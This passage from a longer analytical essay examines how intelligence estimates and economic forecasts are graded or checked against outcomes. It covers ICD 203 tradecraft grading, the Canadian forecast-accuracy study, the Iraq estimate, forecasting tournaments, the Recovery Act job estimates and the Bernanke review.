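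Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20 percent to 80 percent, so they had agreed on the wording but not on the forecast. Because the attack never came, the sentence would have a Brier score of 0.04 if read as 20 percent and 0.64 if read as 80 percent.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a chart that tied phrases to odds. They started with 11 phrases, decided that the evidence could never support such fine distinctions, and cut the list to five. The current American rules, in ODNI's *ICD 203*, contain a similar scale with seven steps. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, and an ICD is an Intelligence Community Directive.)

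| Kent's phrase | Kent's range | Nearest phrase in ICD 203 | ICD 203's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Kent reserved the word "possible", without modifiers, for events that analysts could neither rule out nor put odds on, and he banned phrases such as "serious possibility".

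Kent never got the chart into the estimates. Some colleagues laughed at it, and others, whom he called the "poets", argued that it gave language a false precision. He admitted that they had one good argument, which was that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. A survey by his colleague Wark, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, partly supports this. It found that intelligence readers broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed about many other terms. Kent also suspected that writers facing a hard question look for an expression that sounds definite but absolves them of responsibility.

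Lists like his are now routine. They have multiplied since 2007, according to *Review War and Chance*, a CIA journal's review of a book on uncertainty. In principle, the lists make it possible to score estimates, because a checker could treat every "likely" as roughly 67 percent and compare that with how often the events happened.

### How the graders work

The present grading system grew out of two failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the estimate of Iraq's weapons a year later. Congress passed a reform law in 2004 that required reviews of how well analysts did their work, and ICD 203 turned the requirement into standards in 2007. Nine of them concern what the directive calls tradecraft, meaning the craft of analysis. A report, or "product", should:

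1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources;
2. express and explain its uncertainties;
3. separate the underlying information from the analyst's assumptions and judgments;
4. analyse alternatives;
5. show why the subject matters to the reader and what it implies;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain any change in earlier judgments, or why they stand;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual material where it helps.

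Each year ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards group draws a random sample of products from all the agencies. Two graders separately score each product on each standard from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). They then compare scores and agree on a joint one, and a third grader reviews the result. The group summarises its findings for Congress and recommends training where scores are low. Several agencies run their own versions. The Defense Intelligence Agency draws products at random every six months and gives them to two analysts from a different division, who must explain every score in writing. It reports only combined results because the aim is to improve the process, not to rate individuals.

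Riehle, who spent more than 30 years as an American counterintelligence analyst and ran one of these programmes for the Defense Department, reports that the ODNI group grades every tradecraft standard except number 8, accuracy. If an analyst writes that a coup is very likely by June and none happens, the report can still earn a 3 on every graded standard, provided it describes its sources, weighs the alternatives and argues well. An analyst who correctly predicts a coup in one unexplained sentence will score badly.

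### The case for leaving accuracy out

The reason for the gap is practical. ICD 203 acknowledges that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish and can be evaluated only later, if the necessary information exists. Graders can judge the other eight standards from the text itself.

Some people in the field also think accuracy is the wrong target. MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, has collected their objections. One is that an early warning with a modest chance of being right is worth more than a confident one that arrives too late. Another is that excellent analysis can lead to a wrong forecast and poor analysis to a right one. This second objection is true of any one report and is a good reason not to punish an analyst for a single miss, but it is a much weaker reason not to score several hundred forecasts together, because luck evens out over that many.

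Critics doubt that the grades measure even method well. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, warns that tired graders will tick boxes for superficial signs of quality, and notes that the document describing the scale does not appear to be public. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, whom Riehle cites, found that grades for the same work can vary widely unless the graders train together. Josh Kerbel worries that analysts will write to satisfy the grading criteria and stop thinking creatively. Grades at the Defense Intelligence Agency had improved steadily by 2010, which could mean better analysis or just better compliance.

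Someone could test the standards by checking whether highly graded reports turn out to be right more often. The ODNI group has had some of the data, because it assesses accuracy separately when an agency asks. Its 2016 report for the Office of Naval Intelligence found that 87 percent of the intelligence agencies' judgments about the future "tested accurate", against about 56 percent for the naval office. But it found 45 percent of all the judgments unclear, and it reported accuracy separately from the tradecraft grades. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, has said, without giving figures, that the agency tracks how its judgments hold up and that the results resemble fielding percentages in baseball, which usually exceed 95 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy*, conclude that anyone who wants a balanced picture of the estimates' accuracy has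 "essentially nowhere to turn".

### Reviews that did look back

The idea of checking estimates against events is older than the grading system. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its own assessments of Communist intentions since January 1947. It judged that events had proved 25 correct and three wrong, all about China. It called the remaining eight "not yet proved incorrect". Excluding those eight, the committee was right in 25 of 28 cases, or 89 percent.

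That figure makes the committee's record look better than it was, as its reviewers recognised. The committee had failed to foresee the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and the North Korean attack on South Korea in 1950, perhaps the two most important events of the period. A review that marks only written estimates misses events the analysts never thought to write about. The reviewers also admitted that some of their drafting had been vague enough to leave them a wide margin of error.

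The Korean surprise also led the Americans to review their past judgments, and in 1955 the heads of the agencies agreed to re-examine each national estimate after six months to a year. Marchio (2016, *How Good Is Your Batting Average?*) found that this produced nearly 150 "validity studies" by 1962. Reviewers sorted judgments into those that had held up, those that were flawed and those that could not yet be decided, and most studies concluded that the main judgments had been sound. The studies gave no percentages, and Marchio found no standard method for reaching the verdicts.

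Some of the studies were frank about errors. A review of an estimate on Algeria found that it was wrong in its most important judgment, that a settlement within 12 months was more likely than not. The longest study covered the estimates on the Soviet Union from 1950 to 1957 and listed three serious errors, including a failure to foresee the 1956 uprisings in Eastern Europe or even to hint that they were possible. Abbot Smith, who wrote it, traced the worst political mistakes to a reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc could change. Grading the estimates for clarity would not have revealed this reluctance.

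Other studies encountered warnings that had changed the outcome they predicted. One estimate predicted that Brazil would move further left. The United States then gave Brazil substantial economic aid and the government stayed moderate, so nobody could say whether the forecast had been wrong.

The programme faded out around 1962, and Kent, by then head of the office that wrote the estimates, later said he was relieved. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), Smith wrote that he had tried to work out a batting average and found it impossible. The estimates contained some 25,000 judgments, many of them conditional or hedged. Many others were so easy that a good average would mean as little as a major league team's average against amateurs. In the 1970s somebody kept a running score of political estimates for a year, and half the predicted events were never resolved.

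Richard Kerr, a former deputy head of the CIA, led a review after the Iraq failure. The review found that American intelligence had called events correctly about three times in four, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. It is difficult to say whether that is good without knowing how hard the calls were.

### The Canadian forecasts

The best evidence comes from a small Canadian unit, the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for the Canadian government. Unlike Kent's colleagues, the division was willing to attach numbers to its forecasts, on a scale from 0/10 to 10/10. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, not in the finished versions that officials received. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored about six years of these forecasts, from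 2005 to 2011.

Mandel and Barnes started with 3,881 judgments by 15 analysts. About 60 percent, or 2,315, were plain forecasts, and the rest were conditional ("if X, then Y") or explained something that had already happened. Of the plain forecasts, 1,943 gave a numerical probability, and 1,562 of those had a clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes removed a few of these for other reasons and scored the remaining 1,514. Two experts from outside the division determined the outcomes, and they agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both coded.

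The forecasts were on the right side of even odds 94 percent of the time. The average Brier score was 0.074, where someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. Mandel and Barnes split the score into three parts:

**0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016**

- The 0.240 measures how uncertain the events were. If a share *p* of all the events happened, it equals *p* × (1 − *p*), which is the score of someone who knows only that share and forecasts it every time. Here the share must have been about 40 or 60 percent.
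- The 0.182 measures discrimination. Group the forecasts by the number attached, find how often the events in each group happened, and take the squared gap between that frequency and the overall share. The average over all forecasts is the amount by which the analysts' sorting improved the score.
- The 0.016 is the penalty for poor calibration: the average squared gap between the number attached to each group and how often its events happened.

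The same arithmetic applies to the ten psychiatric patients from the first section. Half of them were violent, so the uncertainty is 0.25. The psychiatrist who said 80 and 20 percent sorted them into groups with rates of violence 0.3 above and below the average. Squaring 0.3 gives 0.09, so the score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16. The psychiatrist who said 100 and 0 percent sorted them equally well but missed each group's true rate by 0.2, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 and gives a score of 0.20.

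The Canadian analysts' discrimination removed 76 percent of the uncertainty (0.182 divided by 0.240), compared with about 20 percent for the best political experts in an earlier study by Tetlock. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. The most useful correction raised forecasts of 75 percent to 90 and forecasts of 90 percent to 100, which cut the typical calibration error from about 13 percentage points to under 5. However, Mandel and Barnes tested the correction on the same forecasts they had fitted it to, and they warn other agencies not to copy it blindly.

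One worry about these results is that they exclude some forecasts. About 20 percent of the numbered forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, and 16 percent of all the plain forecasts had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could". When Mandel and Barnes included the ambiguous cases, coding their outcomes as a quarter, a half or three quarters true, the average score rose to 0.090. Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50 percent gave 0.097. The first check is rather lenient, because a forecast of 90 percent scores only 0.16 when the outcome is coded as a half, but would score 0.41 on average if the event were equally likely to have happened or not. Correcting for this could raise the 0.090 to about 0.14 at most, which is still well below the 0.240 that forecasting the base rate every time would score.

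The choice of questions matters more. Analysts mostly forecast what they chose to write about, and one published example gives a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries will start a war within six months. Most such forecasts would come true without any special knowledge. Tetlock's experts also answered different questions, which makes the comparison with them hard to interpret. But discrimination remained good on the forecasts that expert coders rated as harder.

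Barnes had worked for the secretariat. He classed the analysts as junior or senior and reviewed the coding of difficulty and importance, but outsiders coded the outcomes, which matter most. Mandel has since found similar results in larger sets of forecasts from the same organisation. These results make a fluke unlikely, but they are weak evidence about the American agencies, whose analysts have never published numbers of this kind.

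### Iraq, where an invasion supplied the answer

In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence office dissented on the nuclear point. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that November and found no stockpiles, but those who believed in the weapons could still reply that Iraq was hiding them. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. More than a thousand people then searched the country, with access to its sites, documents and scientists, and found no stockpiles.

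Without the war, the estimate might well have survived as a reasonable judgment about a secretive government. The check was also highly selective, because it tested the estimate that had helped make the case for war. Nobody has opened up other closed countries to see whether the estimates about them were better.

The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs was inaccurate, but the remedy dealt with method. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, notes that the estimate used levels of confidence without explaining them, and that the 2004 law required agencies to express uncertainty properly. Better caveats would have helped readers, but they would not have shown that one of the main sources, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, had made up his story.

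### Tournaments for analysts and amateurs

In 2011 the intelligence agencies' research office, IARPA, set up a contest that avoided most of the difficulties Smith had listed. Research teams gave probabilities for hundreds of precisely worded questions with deadlines, such as whether a named leader would leave office by a certain date. IARPA scored them with the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

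The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won the tournament easily. After two years IARPA dropped the other teams. Each year the project took its most accurate 2 percent of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them to work together. On the whole they did not slip back towards the average the following year, as they should have if their records had been luck. Brief training in probability and working in teams both improved people's forecasts.

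Analysts with security clearances were meanwhile trading forecasts on an internal prediction market. Press reports said that superforecasters beat them by about 30 percent despite having no secret information. That figure compared the project's best formula for combining forecasts with the prices in the analysts' market, so part of the gap may come from the formula rather than from better forecasting. The contest also covered only questions that could be settled, mostly within a year, so it did not test judgments such as what a government will look like in 15 years.

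### Why routine scoring did not follow

Mandel and Barnes give several reasons why agencies seldom score their forecasts: analysts rarely use numbers, nobody routinely records outcomes, and managers may fear the results. Vague wording can be at least partly overcome. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, a MITRE paper, describes a way to score forecasts expressed in words, and reports reasonable calibration in ten published products, including the main judgments of two declassified national estimates. According to *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), researchers using this approach asked analysts what probability a vague forecast implied. The score then depends partly on how readers interpret the forecast, but the forecast's usefulness does too.

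Policymakers' priorities are another argument against scoring estimates for accuracy. A 1980 report that Marchio quotes argued that policymakers already have an objective and mainly want to know what would make it more likely. An accurate estimate may also leave policy unchanged. In October 1990 an American estimate correctly predicted that Yugoslavia would break up within about a year, with severe ethnic violence, but it had little effect on policy, partly because two senior officials thought they knew the country better. The agencies therefore put effort into asking readers whether the reports were useful. But the feedback forms come back mainly from the most and least satisfied readers, and in one ODNI survey only 15 percent of respondents had seen the Office of Naval Intelligence's products.

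Robin Hanson suspects that customers want something other than accuracy, which fits some of this. But it doesn't explain why agencies have repeatedly started scoring their estimates for accuracy and then stopped. They seem to have made an honest attempt and given up because the work was laborious and the results were unflattering.

### Political pressure in 2025 and 2026

Without a record of accuracy, an intelligence agency defends its work largely by its method, so anyone with the power to declare the method unsound can undermine that defence. In 2025 the Trump administration asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to enter the United States. The council concluded that it had not, which weakened the legal case for some deportations. Curlee (2026) writes in *What They Want to Hear* that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of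 national intelligence, removed the council's acting chair after he refused to change the finding. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, had made the original request while working at the White House.

On 20 August 2025 Gabbard announced that she would close the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote a report called *Global Trends* every four years. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that the closure was part of a reorganisation that would leave ODNI with about 1,300 people, down from nearly 2,000 that February. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* says that her team reviewed a draft of the 2025 report and found that it broke professional tradecraft standards to promote a political agenda. The fact sheet gives no examples of the breaches, so outsiders can't judge the finding. Earlier editions are a better test of the group's work. The first, from 1997, looked ahead to 2010,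 and anyone can now compare it with what happened.

The CIA later retracted 19 finished intelligence reports, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, for failing its standards of objectivity. Curlee says that the agency's director offered no evidence. The administration says that it is removing existing bias. Curlee grants that the administration's review of the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference found real problems, including a rushed timetable and the use of a disputed dossier over senior analysts' objections. Betts, in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, thinks that the administration's abuses far outweigh the analysts' lapses, and he expects whichever party is out of power to distrust the agencies from now on. Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026) describes a survey in which CIA analysts worried that political influence was compromising their objectivity.

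One estimate from this period can be checked against what happened. Griffin recounts in *Estimating the estimators* that *The Washington Post* revealed a council report on Iran in March 2026. According to the report, even a large-scale American assault would be unlikely to remove the country's clerical and military establishment. The United States attacked, and according to Curlee's account in July, the regime had survived the death of its supreme leader. The public could compare the forecast with the outcome only because somebody had leaked the report.

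Curlee wants Congress to write the tradecraft standards into law, require written reasons for any retraction and make the agencies' ombudsman independent. These changes would protect the analysts' method from their superiors but would not measure accuracy. They also rely on Congress, which already receives the annual report on the grades. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, reported in November that intelligence sharing with Congress had slowed and at times stopped. Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August 2026, has been reversing some of his predecessors' decisions, but *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) does not list the closure of the Strategic Futures Group among them.

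## Economic forecasts: quantities and effects that no one can observe

Economic forecasters publish their forecasts and put numbers and dates on them, which intelligence analysts mostly avoid doing. This makes some economic forecasts easy to check, but not others. A government economist may announce in one report that the economy will grow by 2 percent next year, that it is now producing 1 percent less than it could, and that a new tax cut will create 500,000 jobs. Statisticians will measure the growth, although they may revise the figure for years. Nobody will ever measure what the economy could have produced. The jobs figure can't be observed either, because it depends on a counterfactual, the number of jobs there would have been without the tax cut.

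### Forecasts of growth

Growth usually means the change in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, adjusted for inflation. Statistical offices publish a first estimate within weeks, from incomplete data, and correct it as tax records and surveys arrive. In 2012 Britain's office reported that the country had entered a second recession soon after that of 2008–09. In June 2013 it revised one of the quarterly falls to zero, so its figures no longer showed a second recession.

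Revisions like that are too small to explain forecasters' record on recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counts a recession whenever output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases, or 12 percent. The table shows how the average private forecast did as each recession approached.

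| Forecast made in | Recessions foreseen, of 153 | False alarms, of 1,153 other years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

Someone who never forecast a recession would have been right 1,153 times. Private forecasters were right 1,150 times in April of the year before the one being forecast, and 1,149 times that October. They beat the person who never forecast a recession only after the year had begun. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which forecasts growth for nearly every country, did no better. In April of the year before, it foresaw six of the 153 recessions.

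This comparison is a little unfair. A growth forecast is a middle estimate, so a forecaster who sees a 30 percent chance of recession should still publish a positive number. When bad years are picked out afterwards, the forecasts for them will be too high, just as forecasts for boom years will be too low. An and colleagues found that even the December forecasts for boom years were about 1.5 points too low.

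The way forecasters revise is harder to excuse. If they took in all the news at once, their next revision would be as likely to go up as down. In recession years they instead cut their forecasts repeatedly, in small steps. Ahir and Loungani, in a VoxEU column, note that the consensus moved every month in those years, but not far enough. Some of this gradual movement occurs because the consensus averages many people who notice bad news at different times. An and colleagues also consider whether forecasters lose more by being wrong than they gain by being right, which would discourage bold forecasts, as it seems to among stock analysts. They lean towards blaming a lack of information, because forecasters miss booms too. I think that is weak evidence, since a forecaster who feared standing out would also underplay a boom.

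The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, publishes its officials' projections four times a year, with a table showing the typical error of several government and private forecasters over the previous 20 years. The Fed expects roughly 70 percent of outcomes to fall within that distance of the forecast. For growth in the following year, the distance has been around two percentage points, so a forecast of 2 percent means that growth will probably be between 0 and 4 percent, with about a one in six chance that the economy shrinks. This range warns readers better than the forecast alone. Anyone can check later whether the ranges were wide enough, and for inflation they were sometimes too narrow. In December 2021 the middle projection for 2022 inflation was 2.6 percent, and the actual rate was nearly 6 percent.

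### Potential output and the natural rate of interest

Potential output is the amount an economy can produce without pushing up inflation. The output gap is the difference between actual and potential output, as a percentage of potential. A negative gap means idle workers and factories, and a positive one means overheating. The natural rate of interest is the rate, after inflation, that would keep the economy at its potential. Nobody can observe any of these three quantities.

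Economists estimate potential output by drawing a smooth trend through past output, or by adding up the available labour, equipment and productivity. With both methods, the estimate for a given year depends on what happens afterwards. If growth is weak for several years, the trend bends down, and economists conclude that earlier output they had considered normal was above potential.

A revision of this kind can reverse the advice to a central bank. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule for setting interest rates:

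**interest rate = natural rate + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap**

Suppose inflation is 2 percent, the central bank's rate is 4 percent, and the country produces $1,000 billion a year. Economists first estimate potential output at $1,020 billion, which makes the output gap about −2 percent. Later they revise potential output to $980 billion, which makes the gap about +2 percent. They then cut their estimate of the natural rate of interest from 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

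| Estimates | Rule's interest rate | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gap −2, natural rate 2 | 2 + 2 + 0 − 1 = 3% | Cut |
| Gap +2, natural rate 2 | 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5% | Raise |
| Gap +2, natural rate 0.5 | 0.5 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 3.5% | Cut |

Actual output and inflation are the same in every row. Revisions this large happen. The economist Athanasios Orphanides found that American officials in the 1970s thought the economy had far more spare capacity than later estimates show. The interest rates of that time look reckless now, but they were close to what a rule like Taylor's recommended on the figures officials had. At the start of 2012, the middle estimate among Fed officials for the long-run interest rate was 4.25 percent, or 2.25 percent after subtracting inflation of 2 percent. By mid-2019 it was 2.5 percent, or 0.5 percent after inflation.

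The 2019 figure is also an estimate, so nobody can call the 2012 figure an error in the ordinary sense. Economists can compare an old estimate only with a newer one, not with the true value. The estimates do have observable consequences, though. If officials believe there is plenty of spare capacity and inflation keeps rising, that is evidence against their estimate, although they can often attribute the rise to an oil shock.

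This indirect check works slowly. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has produced the government's official forecasts since 2010, repeatedly expected a recovery in productivity growth that did not come. Fifteen years of these misses led the OBR, in November 2025, to cut its estimate of underlying productivity growth, which no one can observe, from 1.3 to 1.0 percent a year. That change alone lowered expected tax revenue for 2029–30 by about £16 billion.

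Estimates of potential output also affect how much a government is blamed for its deficit. If the economy is thought to be far below potential, the government can attribute much of its borrowing to the slump, but if the estimate of potential is revised down, the same borrowing looks like overspending. For this reason, the French sociologist Pilmis (2021) argues in *Une science de la prévision économique ?* that any description of the economy that uses potential output contains a political judgment.

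### The jobs attributed to the 2009 Recovery Act

In February 2009, during a deep recession in the United States, Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a package of spending and tax cuts estimated to cost $787 billion. The law required organisations that received the money to report how many jobs it paid for, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, to comment on those reports.

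By the end of September the recipients had reported 640,329 jobs. CBO's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (2009) explains why that count could be too high or too low. Some of the people would have had jobs anyway. On the other side, the reports covered only about a quarter of the money, and left out lower-level subcontractors and the shops where newly paid workers spent their wages. CBO therefore made its own estimate, in four steps:

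1. It sorted the law's provisions into types, such as federal purchases, payments to individuals and tax cuts.
2. It gave each type a range of multipliers. A multiplier is the total output that a dollar of the policy generates over several quarters. If a person receives a dollar and spends 80 cents, the direct effect is 80 cents, and further spending by shopkeepers and suppliers may add to it. The range was 1.0 to 2.5 for federal purchases and 0.1 to 0.5 for a one-year tax cut for people on higher incomes.
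3. It multiplied these figures by the money that had gone out, about $100 billion in spending and $90 billion in tax cuts by September.
4. It converted the extra output into jobs, using estimates of how employment responds to output.

CBO concluded that 600,000 to 1.6 million more people had jobs in the third quarter of 2009 than would have without the law. In March, it had forecast 600,000 to 1.5 million for the same quarter. CBO had kept its multipliers essentially unchanged, so the small difference came from updated figures on the amount and timing of the money.

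Output and employment had been lower than CBO projected at the start of the year. CBO judged that this was because the underlying economy had been weaker than expected, not because the law had been less effective than expected. It explained that the new data could not settle the question, because isolating the law's effect requires knowing the path the economy would have taken without it, and that path "cannot be observed".

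Observed employment is the sum of two unknowns, what employment would have been without the stimulus law and the effect of that law. In January 2009 two economists advising the incoming administration, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, forecast that the country would have 133.9 million jobs in late 2010 without a stimulus and 137.6 million with one. The actual number was roughly 130 million. Each row below is equally consistent with that number.

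| Jobs without the law | Effect of the law | Observed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 126.3 million | +3.7 million, as forecast | 130 million |
| 130 million | none | 130 million |
| 133.9 million, as forecast | −3.9 million | 130 million |

CBO's method always produces a positive estimate of the law's effect on jobs, because it calculates the effect from the money spent and not from employment. It then subtracts this effect from actual employment, whatever that is, to estimate how many jobs there would have been without the law.

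CBO's director, Douglas Elmendorf, acknowledged this on 8 March 2010, in the discussion after a speech to the National Association for Business Economics. His slides, *Fiscal Policy Choices* (Elmendorf 2010), cover the budget outlook, but The American Spectator's article *CBO Director on Stimulus Effects* transcribes the exchange from the video. Elmendorf said that CBO was "repeating the same exercise" and had no independent check on it. When a questioner asked whether the later analysis would have missed a stimulus that failed to do what CBO had forecast, he answered, "That's right."

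*Stimulus Jobs Count* (Riedl 2010), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, correctly points out that even if the economy had lost 30 million jobs, the model would have implied a loss of 31.5 million without the stimulus. But Riedl also treated the loss of more than three million jobs since the law passed as an "abject failure" of the theory behind it. That judgment assumes that employment would otherwise have held up, and the jobs total gave him no more evidence for this assumption than it gave CBO for its own.

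Some evidence points to a weaker underlying economy. Elmendorf recalled that CBO had cut its forecast considerably between January and March 2009, when almost none of the money had gone out. The law can't have caused a decline that came before the spending, so the bottom row is unlikely, but this doesn't help choose between the other two.

### Where better evidence came from

Elmendorf's defence was that the best evidence comes from detailed studies, often done several years later, that compare people who got money sooner with people who got it later. CBO's 2009 report cites such a study of the 2001 tax rebates. The government sent the rebates out in an order that depended on a digit of each taxpayer's Social Security number, which is as good as random, so households still waiting showed what the others would have done without the money. This is about as close as economists get to observing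 a counterfactual. But because both groups live in the same economy, the comparison shows how much of a rebate people spend and gives little evidence about whether their spending creates jobs for others or only raises prices.

CBO eventually revised its multipliers. CBO's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (2014), the fifteenth report in the series, starts the range for federal purchases at 0.5, down from 1.0 in the 2009 report, and the range for payments to individuals at 0.4, down from 0.8. Its estimate for the third quarter of 2009 is between 300,000 and 1.1 million jobs, down from between 600,000 and 1.6 million. CBO's estimates could therefore change, contrary to what Riedl implied, but the correction took years, and even then the top of the range was almost four times the bottom. The range for total jobs never included zero, although some economists thought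 the true effect was zero or negative. CBO had meant its ranges to cover most economists' views, so agreement among peers took the place of validation.

The same problem affects CBO's routine cost estimates for bills. Government Executive's *CBO Chief on the Impossible Job of Gauging How Much Legislation Costs* (2013) quotes a 2013 letter in which Elmendorf wrote that it is often difficult or impossible to isolate a law's effect on the budget, "even in retrospect". The money may be a small part of a large account, Congress may amend a bill after CBO estimates its cost, and many bills never become law.

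Legislation can also change the conditions a forecast assumed. In early 2021 CBO projected that, without new stimulus, employment would not regain its pre-pandemic level until 2024. FactCheck.org's *Both Sides Spin CBO Report in COVID-19 Relief Debate* (2021) describes how a Republican senator and the White House press secretary misquoted that outlook to support opposite positions. Congress then passed a $1.9 trillion package, and employment recovered in mid-2022. The package may have brought the recovery forward by more than a year, or the forecast may have been too low.

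Economists continue to produce such estimates, and the case for them rests on method and peer review. Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024) argue that official cost estimates should more often include a bill's effects on the whole economy, partly because CBO can draw on a large body of research and gets professional feedback on how it uses that research. In February 2026, CBO published the methods behind its estimates for the previous year's tax and spending law, partly to allow external review (CBO 2026). Reviewers can usefully find bad assumptions this way, but they, like CBO, can't observe how the economy would have performed without the law.

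### How forecasters stay credible

Growth forecasts are different because their outcomes are observed every year, and the forecasts are often embarrassingly wrong. According to *What "Being Wrong" Means in the World of Economic Forecasting* (Pilmis, 2015), forecasters seldom treat a miss as somebody's mistake. They attribute it to events that nobody could have anticipated, and the more forecasters missed an event, the more unforeseeable it seems, so a shared failure excuses everyone. A 2023 comment in AB magazine, an accountants' publication, is a clear example of this reasoning. It denies that forecasters are error-prone and attributes their misses to the future being "inherently unforecastable".

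The argument can be true. If nobody could have foreseen the pandemic, missing the 2020 recession is not evidence about forecasters' skill. But the fact that many forecasters missed an event is weak evidence that it was unforeseeable, because they read the same data and each other's forecasts. The same comment criticizes group-think among economists who all expected a slow recovery from the pandemic.

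Pilmis's *Escaping the Reality Test* compares economic forecasters to the magicians whom the anthropologists Henri Hubert and Marcel Mauss analysed in the early twentieth century. The results of both forecasting and magic appear only later, and both rely on trained professionals, special materials and set procedures to remain believable in the meantime. Pilmis does not mean that the models are mumbo-jumbo. He notes in *The Dynamics of Expectations* that forecasters often dismiss comparisons of forecasts with outcomes as irrelevant. A reviewer for the Society of Professional Economists (2019) highlights his finding that they prefer to be assessed by their peers.

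The way forecasters produce a number also protects it from criticism. For *Epistemic participation*, Reichmann (2013) interviewed forecasters and their clients at three institutes in Germany and Austria. A mathematical model supplies only a draft of the institutes' forecasts, though they look like the model's output. For two or three weeks the forecasters discuss the draft with ministries, the central bank, unions and business groups. About a week before publication they present it to some ten senior officials and may still change it. A few hours before the press conference they show the final version to 40 or 50 people. One interest-group representative told Reichmann that by then the people the forecasters had consulted simply nod.

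The institute's specialists in areas such as public finance, the labour market and trade keep adjusting their separate forecasts until no contradictions remain. The forecasters call this *Rundrechnung*, roughly "calculating in a circle". In a later chapter of *Social Interaction, Emotion, and Economic Forecasting*, Reichmann explains that users who helped to make a forecast through such discussions have less reason to reject it. He concedes that the process may not make the numbers more accurate.

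Reichmann doesn't regard the meetings as a trick, and found no evidence that politicians could order the forecast they wanted. A finance ministry knows what it plans to spend next year, so forecasters can learn from asking it. But the meetings would produce agreement whether or not they improved the forecast, and only a record of accuracy can show whether they did. Before recessions, the IMF's forecasts were about as accurate as private ones, which suggests that close contact with governments did not help much in those cases.

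The sociologist Robert Evans, whose studies of British forecasters Reichmann builds on, had reached a similar view of the models. Several models may fit the data about equally well, so forecasters can't choose one on statistical grounds alone and must also choose an economic theory. They rely on professional networks to judge which model to believe and when to override it. In the small team that Evans studied, one person combined the others' contributions and made the final judgments. This kind of expertise can be real, as with Kahneman and Klein's nurses, but forecasters get very little practice because they see perhaps one or two recessions a decade in their own country.

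### Published errors and the Bernanke review

Forecasters could fairly reply that these accounts make them sound more evasive than they are. The Fed prints error ranges beside its projections. British law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts every year, and CBO regularly publishes its own record. The IMF published, as a working paper, the study that found that forecasters foresaw five of 153 recessions and that the IMF did as badly as everyone else. Stock analysts and intelligence agencies do not report their accuracy so publicly. Pilmis himself accepts that forecasters can lose their reputations and clients when they are wrong.

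Forecasting errors have also led to reform. In August 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 4 percent. It reached 11.1 percent in October 2022, and the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report found that the Bank's accuracy had deteriorated badly, but that other central banks and British forecasters had performed similarly. He thought the deterioration was probably inevitable given the shocks of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. This resembles the reasoning Pilmis describes, in which each forecaster's failure is excused because the others failed too.

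Bernanke also found that the Bank's staff were working with seriously outdated software and a main economic model with significant shortcomings, which they had patched with makeshift fixes. He recommended replacing or overhauling both, and having staff routinely point out large forecast errors and explain where they came from. The review was useful even though the excuse for the forecast errors was partly valid. But it happened only because the public could not miss an error that large, and a wrong estimate of potential output or of jobs saved never produces such a visible error.

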